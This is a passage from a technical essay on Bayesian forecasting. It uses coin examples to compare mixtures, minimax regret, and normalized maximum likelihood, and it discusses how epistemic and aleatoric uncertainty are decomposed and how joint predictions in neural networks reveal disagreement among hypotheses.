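Minimizing the worst-case regret gives a forecast of about 0.76, which is a mixture with a weight of about 0.54 on the 0.9 coin. Equal weights would give 0.75. Minimizing the worst-case loss gives 0.6, a mixture with all the weight on the 0.6 coin, because that coin is harder to predict and any other forecast does worse on it.

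Grünwald and Dawid prove the general result that if the set of candidate distributions is closed and includes all averages of its members, the forecast with the smallest worst-case log loss is the member with the highest entropy. Here the set consists of every bias from 0.6 to 0.9, and entropy falls as the bias moves away from 0.5, so that forecast is 0.6.

A forecaster who minimizes worst-case loss over a long record must forecast 0.6 on every toss, even after ninety heads in a row. With the 0.6 coin, expected loss is at least 0.971 bits per toss, and only forecasting 0.6 every time achieves that minimum. If the coin is the 0.9 coin, that forecaster loses an extra 33 bits over a hundred tosses, while a mixture with even weights would lose at most 1 bit more than necessary. Worst-case regret is a much better criterion for a forecaster who hopes to learn from the tosses. Grünwald and Dawid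 stay neutral about minimax rules, but they caution that choosing the highest-entropy distribution can conflict with Bayesian updating.

Both answers lie between 0.6 and 0.9, as they would under any sensible criterion. A forecast of 0.5 has a higher expected loss than 0.6 under both coins, and 0.95 has a higher expected loss than 0.9 under both. So for a single toss, every forecast worth considering is a weighted average of the two coins' probabilities. Hutter proves a complementary result for longer sequences, that no predictor does at least as well as a mixture under every hypothesis and strictly better under at least one.

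### Regret on individual sequences

In the redundancy–capacity theorem, the opponent chooses a hypothesis, and the data are drawn at random from it. Under a stricter standard, the opponent chooses the data directly. For each possible sequence $x$, let $m(x)$ be the probability assigned to it by the hypothesis that fits it best in hindsight. The regret on $x$ is $\log_2\big(m(x)/q(x)\big)$, and the forecaster tries to minimize the largest regret over all sequences.

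The forecaster would like to set $q(x) = m(x)$, but these values add up to more than one unless the hypotheses are all identical. Dividing by their sum $C$ gives the *normalized maximum likelihood* distribution,

$$q^*(x) = \frac{m(x)}{C}, \qquad C = \sum_x m(x).$$

The regret of $q^*$ is $\log_2 C$ on every sequence. Any other distribution gives at least one sequence a lower probability than $q^*$ does, so its regret on that sequence is larger. Therefore $q^*$ has the smallest worst-case regret. *Bayesian Properties of Normalized Maximum Likelihood and its Fast Computation* (Barron, Roos and Watanabe, 2014) credits this result to Shtarkov.

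For two tosses of a coin from the original drawer, $C$ is 1.6. The table compares the distribution with the even mixture.

| Tosses | Best coin's probability | Normalized maximum likelihood | Regret | Even mixture | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads (or two tails) | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.91 |
| A head and then a tail (or the reverse) | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0 |

This distribution is not a mixture of the two coins. The probability of heads then tails is 0.16 for both coins, so it is also 0.16 for any mixture of them, but in the table it is 0.10.

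Barron and colleagues give an even smaller example, with one observation, three possible outcomes and three hypotheses:

$$p_1 = \left(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0\right), \quad p_2 = \left(0, \tfrac12, \tfrac12\right), \quad p_3 = \left(\tfrac27, \tfrac37, \tfrac27\right).$$

The best-fitting hypothesis for each outcome gives it a probability of 1/2, so normalized maximum likelihood gives each outcome 1/3 and has a regret of 0.58 bits. Every ordinary mixture gives the middle outcome at least 3/7, so one of the other outcomes gets at most 2/7 and has a regret of at least 0.81 bits. The only weights that reproduce the uniform distribution are −2/3, −2/3 and 7/3. Barron and colleagues prove that such a combination exists whenever the family contains enough sufficiently different hypotheses, and that it makes the forecasts much easier to compute. The negative weights are used for calculation and do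 not express anyone's degree of belief.

Normalized maximum likelihood usually requires the forecaster to know in advance how long the record will be. If the drawer game lasts two tosses, the forecast for heads after one head is 0.80, the same as from picking the best-fitting coin. If it lasts three, the forecast is 0.71, and for longer games it approaches the even mixture's forecast of 0.68.

In many standard problems the difference from a mixture also fades with length. For a coin of unknown bias, Grünwald and Roos report that normalized maximum likelihood becomes practically indistinguishable from the mixture with the Jeffreys prior. After $n_H$ heads in $t$ tosses, that mixture forecasts heads with probability

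$$\frac{n_H + \tfrac12}{t + 1},$$

which is almost the counting rule that a flat prior produces.

### Very large classes

The classes so far have been small or well behaved, but a theorem by Daniil Ryabko (not the Ryabko of the redundancy–capacity theorem) covers every class of hypotheses about sequences with finitely many possible symbols. Ryabko (2016), in *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors*, measures a predictor by its average divergence from the truth per observation as the record grows, and takes the worst case over the class. Some mixture of countably many hypotheses from the class attains the lowest possible worst-case divergence. For each length of record, the proof selects finitely many hypotheses that together cover nearly everything that any member of the class makes likely. The whole selection is countable because there are countably many lengths.

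In one example, each hypothesis predicts a single infinite sequence of zeros and ones with certainty, and the hypotheses cover every sequence in which one third of the symbols are ones in the long run. The lowest loss a predictor can guarantee across these sequences is 0.918 bits per symbol, the entropy of a coin that gives a one a third of the time. A mixture of countably many of these hypotheses attains that loss, even though each hypothesis is deterministic.

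Ryabko's 2020 book adds a version for finite records. For any predictor, there is a mixture over the class whose expected total loss exceeds the predictor's by at most $8 \log n$ plus a smaller term, under every hypothesis in the class. He also shows that no constant could replace the logarithm for every class. If the truth belongs to the class, a forecaster who avoids mixtures therefore gains at most an amount per observation that shrinks to zero as the record grows. The theorem does not give a way to find the right weights, and finding them may be very hard for a complicated class.

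Without that proviso the conclusion can fail completely. In *Things Bayes can't do*, Ryabko starts from typical records of the same one-third coin. Each record has one hypothesis, which forecasts as the coin does while the data follow that record, then predicts the symbol 2 forever after the first departure. If the data follow one of these records exactly, the matching hypothesis has a loss of 0.918 bits per symbol, and so does the plain one-third coin, which is not in the class.

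Every mixture over the class does much worse on some of the records. It loses the same 0.918 bits per symbol, plus another 0.918 because it must spread its weight over the many records that might be the right one. Its total loss of 1.84 bits per symbol is higher than the 1.58 bits of a forecaster who gives the three symbols equal probabilities, and the regret grows in proportion to the length of the record.

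The example is artificial, and it needs an uncountable class, since on a countable class the $\log_2(1/w)$ bound limits the mixture's extra loss whatever the data. But Ryabko knows of no general test for whether a large class is safe. He recommends a model class large enough to include the process that generates the data, even if that raises the worst-case loss, because otherwise "any combination of predictors in the model class may be useless". In his example, adding the plain coin to the class would be enough.

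### When every hypothesis is wrong

Omitting the true hypothesis can cause trouble in simple finite classes as well as strange infinite ones. Suppose the forecaster believes that the coin on the table is one of the two from the drawer, with bias 0.8 or 0.2, but it is a third coin with bias 0.6. Heads are more common than tails, so the odds for the 0.8 coin tend to grow. After a hundred tosses they are typically about a trillion to one, and the forecast for heads is 0.8.

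That forecast has an expected extra loss of 0.15 bits per toss compared with the truth. A forecaster who ignored every toss and kept saying 0.5 would have an extra loss of only 0.03 bits. An average with a constant weight of two thirds on the 0.8 coin would forecast exactly 0.6 and have no extra loss, but it needs the other hypothesis, which Bayes' rule discarded.

Posteriors generally behave this way when the model is wrong. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* proves that, under suitable conditions, the posterior concentrates near the hypothesis with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. Here that is the 0.8 coin, with a divergence of 0.15 bits against 0.55 for the 0.2 coin. The nearest single hypothesis may still forecast poorly. In an example with normal distributions, *Better together?* (2017) finds that the prior's forecast can be closer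 to the truth than the posterior's, which is also the case for these coins.

This is consistent with the regret bound, because the mixture's total loss stays within 1 bit of the 0.8 coin's. The bound compares the mixture only with its own hypotheses, and a forecaster who always predicts 0.6 is not one of them. The mixture averages over whole sequences, so it assumes that a single coin produced all the tosses. The constant average corresponds to drawing a fresh coin before each toss. Adding that process as a third hypothesis with some prior weight would follow Ryabko's advice to enlarge the class, and the ordinary posterior would then concentrate on it.

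McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, change the method of weighting instead. They start from the fact that, for independent observations $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the Bayesian posterior is the set of weights $Q$ that minimizes

$$-\frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \sum_h Q(h) \log p_h(x_i) + \frac{D(Q \,\|\, \text{prior})}{n}.$$

As the data accumulate, the second term disappears. The first is an average of the hypotheses' separate losses, and the way to minimize an average is to put all the weight on the smallest one. McLatchie and colleagues move the logarithm outside the inner sum, so that the first term becomes the loss of the averaged forecast:

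$$-\frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \log \sum_h Q(h)\,p_h(x_i) + \frac{D(Q \,\|\, \text{prior})}{n}.$$

For the third coin, these weights would settle near two thirds and one third. They still concentrate on a single hypothesis if that hypothesis is true. But there is no simple rule, like Bayes' rule, for updating them when a new observation arrives.

Averaging keeps an advantage over picking a single estimate even when no hypothesis is true. Feder and Polyanskiy cite results for a broad family of one-parameter models in which a plug-in forecaster's regret grows at a rate proportional to the variance of the data divided by the variance under the best hypothesis. If the data have four times the variance under that hypothesis, the regret grows four times as fast as for an optimal predictor.

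A trained network's forecast for the third coin depends on whether that coin was in its training data. A network trained on enough tosses of it will forecast 0.6, whatever hypotheses its designers had in mind. But if a network has learned the Bayesian forecast for the drawer and is given tosses of the third coin only after training, its forecasts will drift towards 0.8.

Every rule in this section returns a single distribution, because log loss needs one probability for each outcome. A single forecast is therefore no evidence that the forecaster holds weights. For the 0.6 and 0.9 coins, a forecast of 0.76 could come from someone who gives the 0.9 coin a 54 percent chance, or from someone who treats the coins as an unweighted credal set and minimizes worst-case regret.

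## What does the averaged forecast leave out?

Even a forecaster who does hold weights reports only an average. With the drawer's two coins, anyone who knows the biases can work back from the forecast to the weights. Only a weight of 0.8 on the 0.8 coin and 0.2 on the 0.2 coin gives a forecast of 0.68. If a fair coin is added to the drawer, different weights can give the same forecast. Weights of 0.1 on each biased coin and 0.8 on the fair one give heads a probability of 0.5, as do weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, or any others that are equal for the two biased coins. If the bias can be anything between 0 and 1, the forecast for heads is the mean of the posterior over the bias, and infinitely many distributions have a mean of 0.5.

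### Three coins, one forecast

Suppose a forecaster faces three coins in separate games. The forecaster knows that the fair coin has a bias of 0.5. The drawer coin has a bias of either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal probability. The uniform coin's bias is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The table gives the forecast for heads on each coin's next toss.

| Tosses so far | Fair coin | Drawer coin | Uniform coin |
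|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 head | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.667 |
| 2 heads | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 10 heads | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.92 |

The forecasts agree only in the first row. One head moves the drawer coin's forecast slightly further than the uniform coin's, but after ten heads the drawer coin's forecast has levelled off at 0.80 while the uniform coin's is still rising towards 1.

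A posterior can also change completely and leave the forecast where it was. In *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* (2013), the computer scientist Judea Pearl describes a defective machine that makes 49 percent two-headed coins, 49 percent two-tailed coins and 2 percent fair ones. The forecast of heads for a coin from this machine is 0.5, even though the coin is almost certainly not fair. If it lands heads, the forecast rises to 0.99. If it then lands tails, the coin must be fair, and the forecast returns to 0.5 and stays there.

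### Splitting the forecast's entropy

The entropy of the forecast is 1 bit for all three coins, but it has different origins. Let $f = \sum_h w_h\,p_h$ be the averaged forecast. Under each hypothesis, the expected log loss of $f$ is an entropy plus a divergence, and averaging these sums over the hypotheses gives the entropy of $f$ itself:

$$H(f) = \sum_h w_h\,H(p_h) + \sum_h w_h\,D(p_h \,\|\, f).$$

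The first sum is the average entropy of the hypotheses' forecasts, which is the loss that would remain if someone revealed which hypothesis is true. The second is again the mutual information, now between the hypothesis and a single outcome. It measures how much the hypotheses disagree about that outcome, and it is zero only if every hypothesis with nonzero weight makes the same forecast.

| | Entropy of forecast (bits) | Average entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) | Variance of the bias |
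|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Drawer coin | 1 | 0.722 | 0.278 | 0.090 |
| Uniform coin | 1 | 0.721 | 0.279 | 0.083 |

Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) point out in *Subjective Risk Decomposition* that the total depends only on the averaged forecast, so the decomposition can distinguish two posteriors with the same forecast only by how the total divides. The division separates the fair coin from the other two but hardly separates those two from each other. If the drawer's biases were about 0.1997 and 0.8003 instead of 0.2 and 0.8, its mutual information would exactly match the uniform coin's. After one head, the forecasts would still differ, at 0.680 for the drawer and 0.667 for the uniform coin. So a predictor's forecast and mutual information together do not identify its posterior.

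The last two columns rank the coins differently. The drawer coin has the larger variance, but the uniform coin has slightly larger mutual information. Alamri and colleagues trace such differences to the penalty, since the disagreement term is mutual information under log loss and variance under squared error. In one of their examples, a bias spread evenly from 0.45 to 0.85 is shifted down to 0.3 to 0.7. The variance stays the same, but the mutual information falls from 0.043 to 0.039 bits, because a gap of a given size adds more log loss when the probabilities are closer to 0 or 1.

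### Why the loss on one toss cannot reward the difference

One might hope to train a predictor to report its whole posterior by penalizing bad reports. Suppose a forecaster submits a distribution $Q$ over the coin's bias before a single toss, and a scoring rule assigns a penalty $S(Q, \text{heads})$ or $S(Q, \text{tails})$. A forecaster who gives heads a probability $f$ expects a penalty of

$$f\,S(Q, \text{heads}) + (1-f)\,S(Q, \text{tails}).$$

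This expression depends on the forecaster's beliefs only through $f$. For all three coins $f$ is 0.5, so a report that minimizes the expected penalty for one coin minimizes it for all of them. No scoring rule of this kind can therefore make the honest report the single best one in each game.

Ordinary log loss depends only on the mean of $Q$. Scoring a report instead by the average log loss of its biases, each weighted by its reported probability, is worse because it rewards forecasters for hiding their uncertainty. For the drawer coin, an honest report that gives biases of 0.2 and 0.8 equal probability has an average loss of 1.32 bits, while a false report that the coin is certainly fair has a loss of 1 bit.

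Jessica explains in *Calibration “resolves” epistemic uncertainty*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, that there is no ground truth to score such a report against. The toss shows heads or tails, not a bias of 0.8. The post summarizes papers by Viktor Bengs and colleagues which prove that no loss function rewards honest reports of distributions over probabilities the way a proper scoring rule rewards honest reports of probabilities. Pearl similarly argues that a rational person bets the same way on a single event whether they believe in a two-stage lottery or the equivalent one-stage lottery.

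The argument holds only for a single toss. Over a sequence, log loss penalizes a predictor that stays at 0.5 after the drawer coin lands heads, and joint predictions of several tosses distinguish the three coins. Training therefore rewards a network for responding correctly to the tosses so far, but never for showing before the first toss how it would respond.

### Jaynes's density over probabilities

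The physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed a way to write down what the forecast omits. For a proposition $A$, such as "the next toss is heads", he introduced a family of further propositions $A_p$, one for each number $p$ between 0 and 1. $A_p$ states that the probability of $A$ is $p$ regardless of any other evidence $E$:

$$P(A \mid A_p, E) = p.$$

A state of belief about $A$ is then a density $g(p)$ over these propositions, called the *$A_p$ distribution*, and the forecast is its mean, $\int_0^1 p\,g(p)\,dp$. For the fair coin, the density is a single spike at 0.5. For the drawer coin it is two equal spikes at 0.2 and 0.8, and for the uniform coin it is flat. In *Higher Order Probabilities*, the philosopher Henry Kyburg (2013) credits the condition that the forecast equal the mean to Jaynes's 1958 lectures, among other sources, and notes that a cunning bettor could exploit anyone who violated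 it.

When the evidence is another toss of the same coin, the density shows exactly how far the forecast will move. A head multiplies $g(p)$ by $p$, and dividing by the old mean $f$ makes the result a density again. The new forecast is therefore

$$\frac{E[p^2]}{E[p]} = f + \frac{\text{variance}}{f}.$$

A head raises the forecast by 0.09/0.5, or 0.18, for the drawer coin and by 0.167 for the uniform coin. A tail lowers the forecast by the variance divided by $1-f$. Pearl's example of a coin from the basement of a dishonest gambler has much less spread. The coin has an 80 percent chance of being fair, a 10 percent chance of a bias of 0.6 and a 10 percent chance of a bias of 0.4. The variance is only 0.002, so one head raises the forecast from 0.5 to 0.504. Later steps depend on more than the initial variance, which is why the order of the drawer and uniform coins reverses after a long run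 of heads.

The phrase "regardless of any other evidence" can't cover all evidence, because someone who sees the fair coin land will give heads a probability of 1 or 0, whatever $A_p$ states. Pearl considers a hidden bell that rings if and only if the coin lands heads. Hearing the bell would reveal the result, but learning that it exists makes nobody less sure that a normal coin has a 50 percent chance of heads. He concludes that the spread should reflect uncertainty about the causes of the event, not its consequences. He also reports a warning from the statistician Bruno de Finetti that someone free to choose which possibilities to consider can produce any spread around the same forecast. The spread therefore depends on the model of the coin, and two people who agree on the forecast can disagree about the spread because their models differ.

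### Is this only a hierarchical model?

Readers trained in statistics tend to object that Jaynes's construction is not new. In an ordinary *hierarchical model*, the coin has an unknown bias $\theta$ with a prior on it, and $\theta$ determines the chance of heads. The proposition $A_p$ is then the statement that $\theta = p$.

Kyburg makes the general case in a 1987 paper. He assigns each pair of a hypothesis and an outcome the probability of the hypothesis times the probability of the outcome under that hypothesis. This gives an ordinary joint distribution, and the "second-order" probability of a hypothesis is the total over its pairs. To choose between two bets, one compares their average payoffs over all the pairs. Averaging over just the outcomes, weighted by their forecast probabilities, gives the same result. Kyburg concludes that second-order probabilities "have nothing to contribute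 conceptually".

Kyburg is right about the mathematics, and defenders of higher-order probabilities mostly accept it. *The Random Conditional Distribution for Higher-Order Probabilistic Inference* (2019) states that such probabilities exist but are conditional expectations derived entirely from the original model. Pearl agrees that no new notation is necessary, because anyone who writes down a model of the coin has already specified how the forecast would respond to new facts. The objection shows that the joint distribution contains the missing information, but not that the forecast does, since the forecast is only the joint distribution's total for each outcome. Kyburg himself concedes that looking only at such totals can lose information.

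Jaynes's density lets a forecaster store and update one curve instead of keeping every piece of evidence about a coin. This works if the evidence bears on the next toss only through the coin's bias, as it does for the coins above, but it can fail for other processes. Suppose a machine is equally likely to be of two types. One type tosses a fair coin every time, and the other tosses a fair coin once and then repeats the result forever. Both types give the first toss a 0.5 chance of heads, so the density is a single spike at 0.5, and the mutual information between the type and the first toss is zero. After one head, though, the forecast for the second toss rises to 0.75. A forecaster could predict this change from the posterior over full hypotheses, but not from the density for the first toss.

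### What the missing information is for

Someone who maximizes expected payoff on a single bet at fixed odds needs only the forecast. Whether they should treat the three coins differently anyway is a question about decisions under ambiguity. The information the forecast leaves out matters as soon as the forecaster can observe more before acting.

The disagreement among the hypotheses determines how fast a predictor should learn. A current forecast of 0.5 isn't enough to calculate whether the forecast after a head should be 0.5, 0.504, 0.68 or 0.99, each of which is correct for one of the coins above.

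The disagreement among the hypotheses also determines how much another observation is expected to improve the forecast. One toss of the drawer coin lowers the expected loss on the next toss from 1 bit to 0.90. For the uniform coin it falls to 0.92, and for the fair coin it stays at 1. Pearl borrows a medical example from the statistician David Spiegelhalter. A patient at a specialist clinic has a 10 percent chance of gastric cancer, based only on how common the disease is there. The doctor would rather ask questions than act on that figure. If the probability is still 10 percent after the questions, it may be reasonable to go ahead with an endoscopy, because more questions are unlikely to change the estimate.

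Machine-learning researchers also use mutual information to decide which examples to pay someone to label. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) compares it with the forecast's total entropy and finds that choosing examples by mutual information leads to more accurate models. An example with a fair-coin label has the highest possible entropy, but labelling it teaches the model nothing. Mutual information is still an imperfect guide, because it counts information about the hypothesis that may not improve the forecasts of interest. One toss gives almost as much information about the drawer coin as about the uniform coin, but it improves the next forecast more for the drawer coin.

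Disagreement is a less reliable sign of when to distrust a forecast. If the hypotheses disagree strongly, the forecast is provisional and a little evidence may overturn it, but agreement doesn't show that the forecast is right. For the forecaster who mistakes the 0.6 coin for one of the drawer's, the mutual information falls almost to zero as the tosses accumulate, even though the forecast settles on the wrong value. *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (2025) argues that current measures of a model's ignorance miss such errors. Bickford Smith and colleagues likewise insist that a model must be compared with outside data before it can be trusted, because its uncertainty describes its own beliefs. In an experiment by Alamri and colleagues, neural networks trained on few examples were overconfident, and more data made them more uncertain while bringing them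 closer to the truth.

### "Epistemic" and "aleatoric" uncertainty

Many researchers call the mutual-information term *epistemic* uncertainty (relating to knowledge) and the average entropy *aleatoric* uncertainty (relating to chance). They also commonly define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data can remove. Both definitions fit the drawer coin, because enough tosses reveal which coin it is and the entropy of the forecast falls from 1 bit to 0.722 bits, a drop equal to the mutual information.

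Mutual information can differ greatly from the actual long-run fall in entropy, even for the uniform coin. Its mutual information is 0.279 bits, which is the average fall that the forecaster expects. But if the coin's bias is 0.5, unlimited tosses will leave the entropy of the forecast at 1 bit, and if the bias is 0.95, the entropy will fall by 0.71 bits. Bickford Smith and colleagues make this criticism in general. In simulations with simple models that are certain to find the truth eventually, they show that mutual information can be a poor estimate of the long-run fall when data are scarce. It was a better estimate of how much the next observation would reveal about the model's parameters, which they suggest is why it works for choosing data.

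They find "aleatoric" just as overloaded. Researchers use it for the average entropy of the hypotheses, the randomness of the training data and the randomness of the test data. If the coin is the 0.6 coin but the forecaster believes it came from the drawer, the average entropy of the hypotheses is 0.722 bits per toss, while the real randomness of the tosses is 0.971 bits per toss.

The split between mutual information and average entropy also depends on the model's level of detail. Pearl observes that, given a coin's initial position and spin, a full mechanical description of the toss would make nearly every outcome certain. If the hypotheses specify those initial conditions, the fair coin's 1 bit of entropy is all mutual information, though the forecast is still 0.5. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) likewise treats a die roll as random only relative to a model that leaves out the microscopic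 details, but argues that some randomness in fundamental physics is part of the theory itself.

Past tosses do not help predict the spin of the next one, so the detailed model contains "epistemic" uncertainty that a longer record of tosses cannot reduce. Young (2026) proves a theorem about this kind of mismatch in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. A hidden bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability. All the training examples come from one region, where the labels are fair coin flips whatever the hidden bit is. The predictor has to forecast a label in another region, where the label always equals the hidden bit. The forecast is 0.5, the average entropy is zero and the mutual information is 1 bit. Any number of further training examples would leave the mutual information at 1 bit, but a single example from the other region would reduce it to zero. "Epistemic" uncertainty therefore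 cannot be defined as both the mutual-information term and the part that more training data removes.

Young proposes dividing the mutual information into a part that more of the same data can remove and a part that only different data can remove. An engineer cannot determine which kind of data to collect from a single number for epistemic uncertainty. The result does not require the other region to be completely absent from training. If one training example in a million came from that region, a thousand examples would still leave an expected 0.999 bits.

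New data can even create mutual information. In another of Young's examples, a hidden bit and the outcome are independent fair coin flips, and a sensor reports whether they match. Knowing the hidden bit would not help predict the outcome before the sensor's report, but would reveal it afterwards. The mutual information between the two rises from 0 to 1 bit, while the forecast stays at 0.5.

*A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) proves that the mutual-information term falls to zero with unlimited data if, among other conditions, the data are enough to recover the true solution. Young's example doesn't meet that condition, because both values of the hidden bit fit the training data equally well, so the two results are compatible. The problem arises when the available data can't distinguish between the hypotheses.

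Alamri and colleagues report that Sale and co-authors (2026) defend the traditional division on the grounds that "reducible" always means reducible within a stated set-up, which may allow more data, new kinds of measurement or a richer class of models. Young anticipates this defence and answers that it concedes the point, since researchers' methods often assume that more of the same data will be enough. Both sides accept that the division depends on what can change, and they disagree mainly about whether the old terms are still useful. Alamri and colleagues give an example in which the model has to change. Networks with only one or two hidden units, trained on 20,000 examples, remained more uncertain than the true probabilities warranted. More data did not remove this excess, so the usual test would class it as aleatoric, but making the networks wider eliminated it.

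## Can the disagreement be recovered from the predictor's outputs?

A *joint prediction*, which gives probabilities to several outcomes together, reveals more about the posterior than a forecast for one toss does. A coin with bias $\theta$ produces $n$ heads in a row with probability $\theta^n$, so a forecaster who doesn't know the bias gives that run a probability equal to the average of $\theta^n$ over the posterior. The average of $\theta$ is 0.5 for the fair coin, the drawer coin and the uniform coin, but the averages of its higher powers differ.

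| Probability of | Fair coin | Drawer coin | Uniform coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 head | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 heads in a row | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.333 |
| 3 heads in a row | 0.125 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| 4 heads in a row | 0.063 | 0.206 | 0.20 |
| 10 heads in a row | 0.001 | 0.054 | 0.091 |

In the second row, the excess over 0.25 is the variance of the bias. The complete list of averages, one for each $n$, determines the posterior over the bias exactly, but a finite part of the list is generally not enough. For example, a coin whose bias is equally likely to be 0.211 or 0.789 gives every sequence of up to three tosses the same probability as a coin whose bias is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The probabilities first differ at four tosses, where four heads has probability 0.194 for the first coin and 0.200 for the second.

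Multiplying the successive forecasts of a network that reads sequences gives a joint prediction. An ordinary image classifier has no input for an earlier label, so multiplying its separate forecasts treats the labels as independent, as if every coin were the fair one.

### Why joint predictions matter for decisions

*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) describes two forecasters who both give a coin a 2/3 probability of landing heads. The first is sure that the coin has that bias. The second thinks that the coin always lands the same way, with a 2/3 probability that it is always heads and a 1/3 probability that it is always tails. The first gives ten tails in a row a probability of 1 in 59,049, while the second gives it 1 in 3.

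The next example is a service that recommends two films to a user and succeeds if the user enjoys at least one. Users come in two equally common types. One type loves film A and hates film B, and the other has the opposite taste, so each film has a 50 percent chance of success. Films C and D are mildly pleasant to everyone and have a 62 percent chance each. A service that ranks films by their separate chances recommends C and D, and about 13 percent of users enjoy neither. Recommending A and B pleases almost everyone, but the service can find that pair only from a joint prediction, in which a user who dislikes A is nearly certain to like B.

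The difference grows when choices also produce information. Suppose nine slot machines pay out half the time, and a tenth either always pays or never does, with equal probability. The best plan is to try the tenth machine once, stay if it pays and leave otherwise, which earns 0.75 per play on average in the long run. An agent that has only a separate forecast for each machine's next play can't distinguish the tenth machine from the others, because all ten forecasts are 50%.

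Wen and colleagues also prove that an agent acting on a joint prediction comes within $\sqrt{2d}$ of the best achievable expected payoff, provided that payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and depend only on the predicted outcomes. Here $d$ is the expected divergence, in natural-log units, from the correct joint prediction to the agent's. A divergence of 0.01 bits guarantees an expected payoff within 0.12 of the best. Their theorem for slot machines is weaker in practice. It covers an agent that imagines many rounds of play, infers each machine's payout rate from them and picks the machine with the highest inferred rate. With ten machines, the agent must imagine 20,000 rounds before one of the theorem's error terms falls to 0.05 per play.

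Another of their theorems applies even when nobody scores the joint predictions. It concerns a learner that updates its memory after each observation without revisiting earlier data. If its one-step forecasts from some point on lose at most $\epsilon$ in total compared with the Bayesian ones, its memory at that point must keep all but $\epsilon$ of the information that the past contains about the joint future. Such a learner can't store only the current forecast of 0.5 and discard what distinguishes the three coins. The theorem constrains a transformer less, because a transformer can reread the earlier observations in its context at every step.

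*Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point with a drawing that might be a rabbit or a duck. A classifier gives each label a probability of 0.5. If people split evenly, two people's labels are independent and each of the four possible pairs has probability 0.25. If the drawing is clear to people but the classifier has seen too little data, the two labels always match, so rabbit–rabbit and duck–duck each have probability 0.5. Osband and colleagues prove that a predictor with a small log loss on single labels can still lead to decisions no better than random guessing, whereas a small log loss on joint predictions ensures nearly optimal decisions.

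An *epinet* is a small network added to an ordinary classifier to produce joint predictions. It takes a random number $z$ as an extra input. The joint prediction multiplies the forecasts made with the same $z$, then averages these products over $z$. This has the form of a Bayesian mixture, with $z$ in the role of the hypothesis. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, adding the epinet barely changed the log loss on single labels. The classifier and epinet together had a better joint log loss than an ensemble of 100 networks, with fewer parameters than two of those networks.

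Some researchers found joint scores less useful. Wen and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Wang and co-authors which states that, in practice, joint scores depend almost entirely on the one-label scores. Osband and colleagues concede part of this. When inputs are complex, a randomly chosen group may have to be very large before its joint score adds information, so they test on specially sampled groups instead. Knowing one photograph's label helps little in predicting the label of another random photograph, but it helps a lot in predicting a second label for the same photograph.

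In *Position*, Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026) raise a different objection, that a mixture can express disagreement only among the hypotheses it contains. They trained five networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then mixed in pictures of house numbers. The networks did not disagree systematically more about the house numbers than about the photographs. Better joint predictions would not fix this, because five networks that make the same mistake also agree about pairs of labels.

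### Training on pairs of answers

The previous section showed that no penalty based on a single toss can reward an honest report of the posterior. A penalty based on two tosses of the same coin can reward an honest report of its variance. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, build a training method on this. They collect two independent answers to each question and train a model with ordinary log loss to predict the pair. The model predicts one answer alone and the other after seeing the first, which they call cheating. If a model already knows the true probabilities, seeing one answer doesn't help it predict the other. The variance of the true probability of an answer $y$ around the model's forecast is

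$$p(y)\,\big[p(y \mid y) - p(y)\big],$$

where $p(y \mid y)$ is the forecast for $y$ after the model has seen $y$ as the other answer. For the drawer coin this gives 0.5 × (0.68 − 0.5) = 0.09, and for the fair coin it gives zero.

Johnson and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated on pairs exactly when its mean and covariance are right for each group of questions that it can't tell apart. This group takes the place of the posterior over hypotheses. Because the pairs come from the real process, the method can detect a gap that the model's own hypotheses don't account for. For example, pairs of real tosses would reveal the error of the forecaster who mistakes the 0.6 coin for one from the drawer.

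One test of this used CIFAR-10H, in which more than 50 people labelled each photograph. The models predicted the share of people who chose each label. An ensemble of eight networks had an estimated variance of 0.014, but its actual squared error was 0.053. When the task was made harder, its estimate stayed at 0.014 while its error rose to 0.148. For the better of the two pair-trained models, the estimate was 0.054 and the error was 0.052 on the original task, and 0.153 and 0.150 on the harder one.

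In another experiment, a transformer with 19 million parameters answered requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π" with varied statements about the digit. Johnson and colleagues measured its confidence in an answer $y$ as $p(y)/p(y \mid y)$, the probability of $y$ divided by its probability after the model has been shown $y$ as a true answer. If a model has no idea what the digit is and can only answer by naming one, it gives 7 a probability of 0.1 at first and 1 after seeing 7 as a true answer, so its confidence is 0.1. For a calibrated model, the expected share of false answers is at most one minus the average confidence. This bound mostly held for the transformer, and filtering by confidence removed false answers better than the older methods they tried. But for a few malformed answers the confidence was 10,000 or more, when it should never exceed 1, which is a sign that the model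 was badly calibrated on them.

The method needs two independent answers to the same question. These can be available for a labelled photograph, but not for a passage of text with only one known continuation. The method also recovers only a mean and a covariance, so a pair-trained model could not distinguish a coin whose bias is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 from one whose bias is equally likely to be 0.211 or 0.789.

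### De Finetti's theorem

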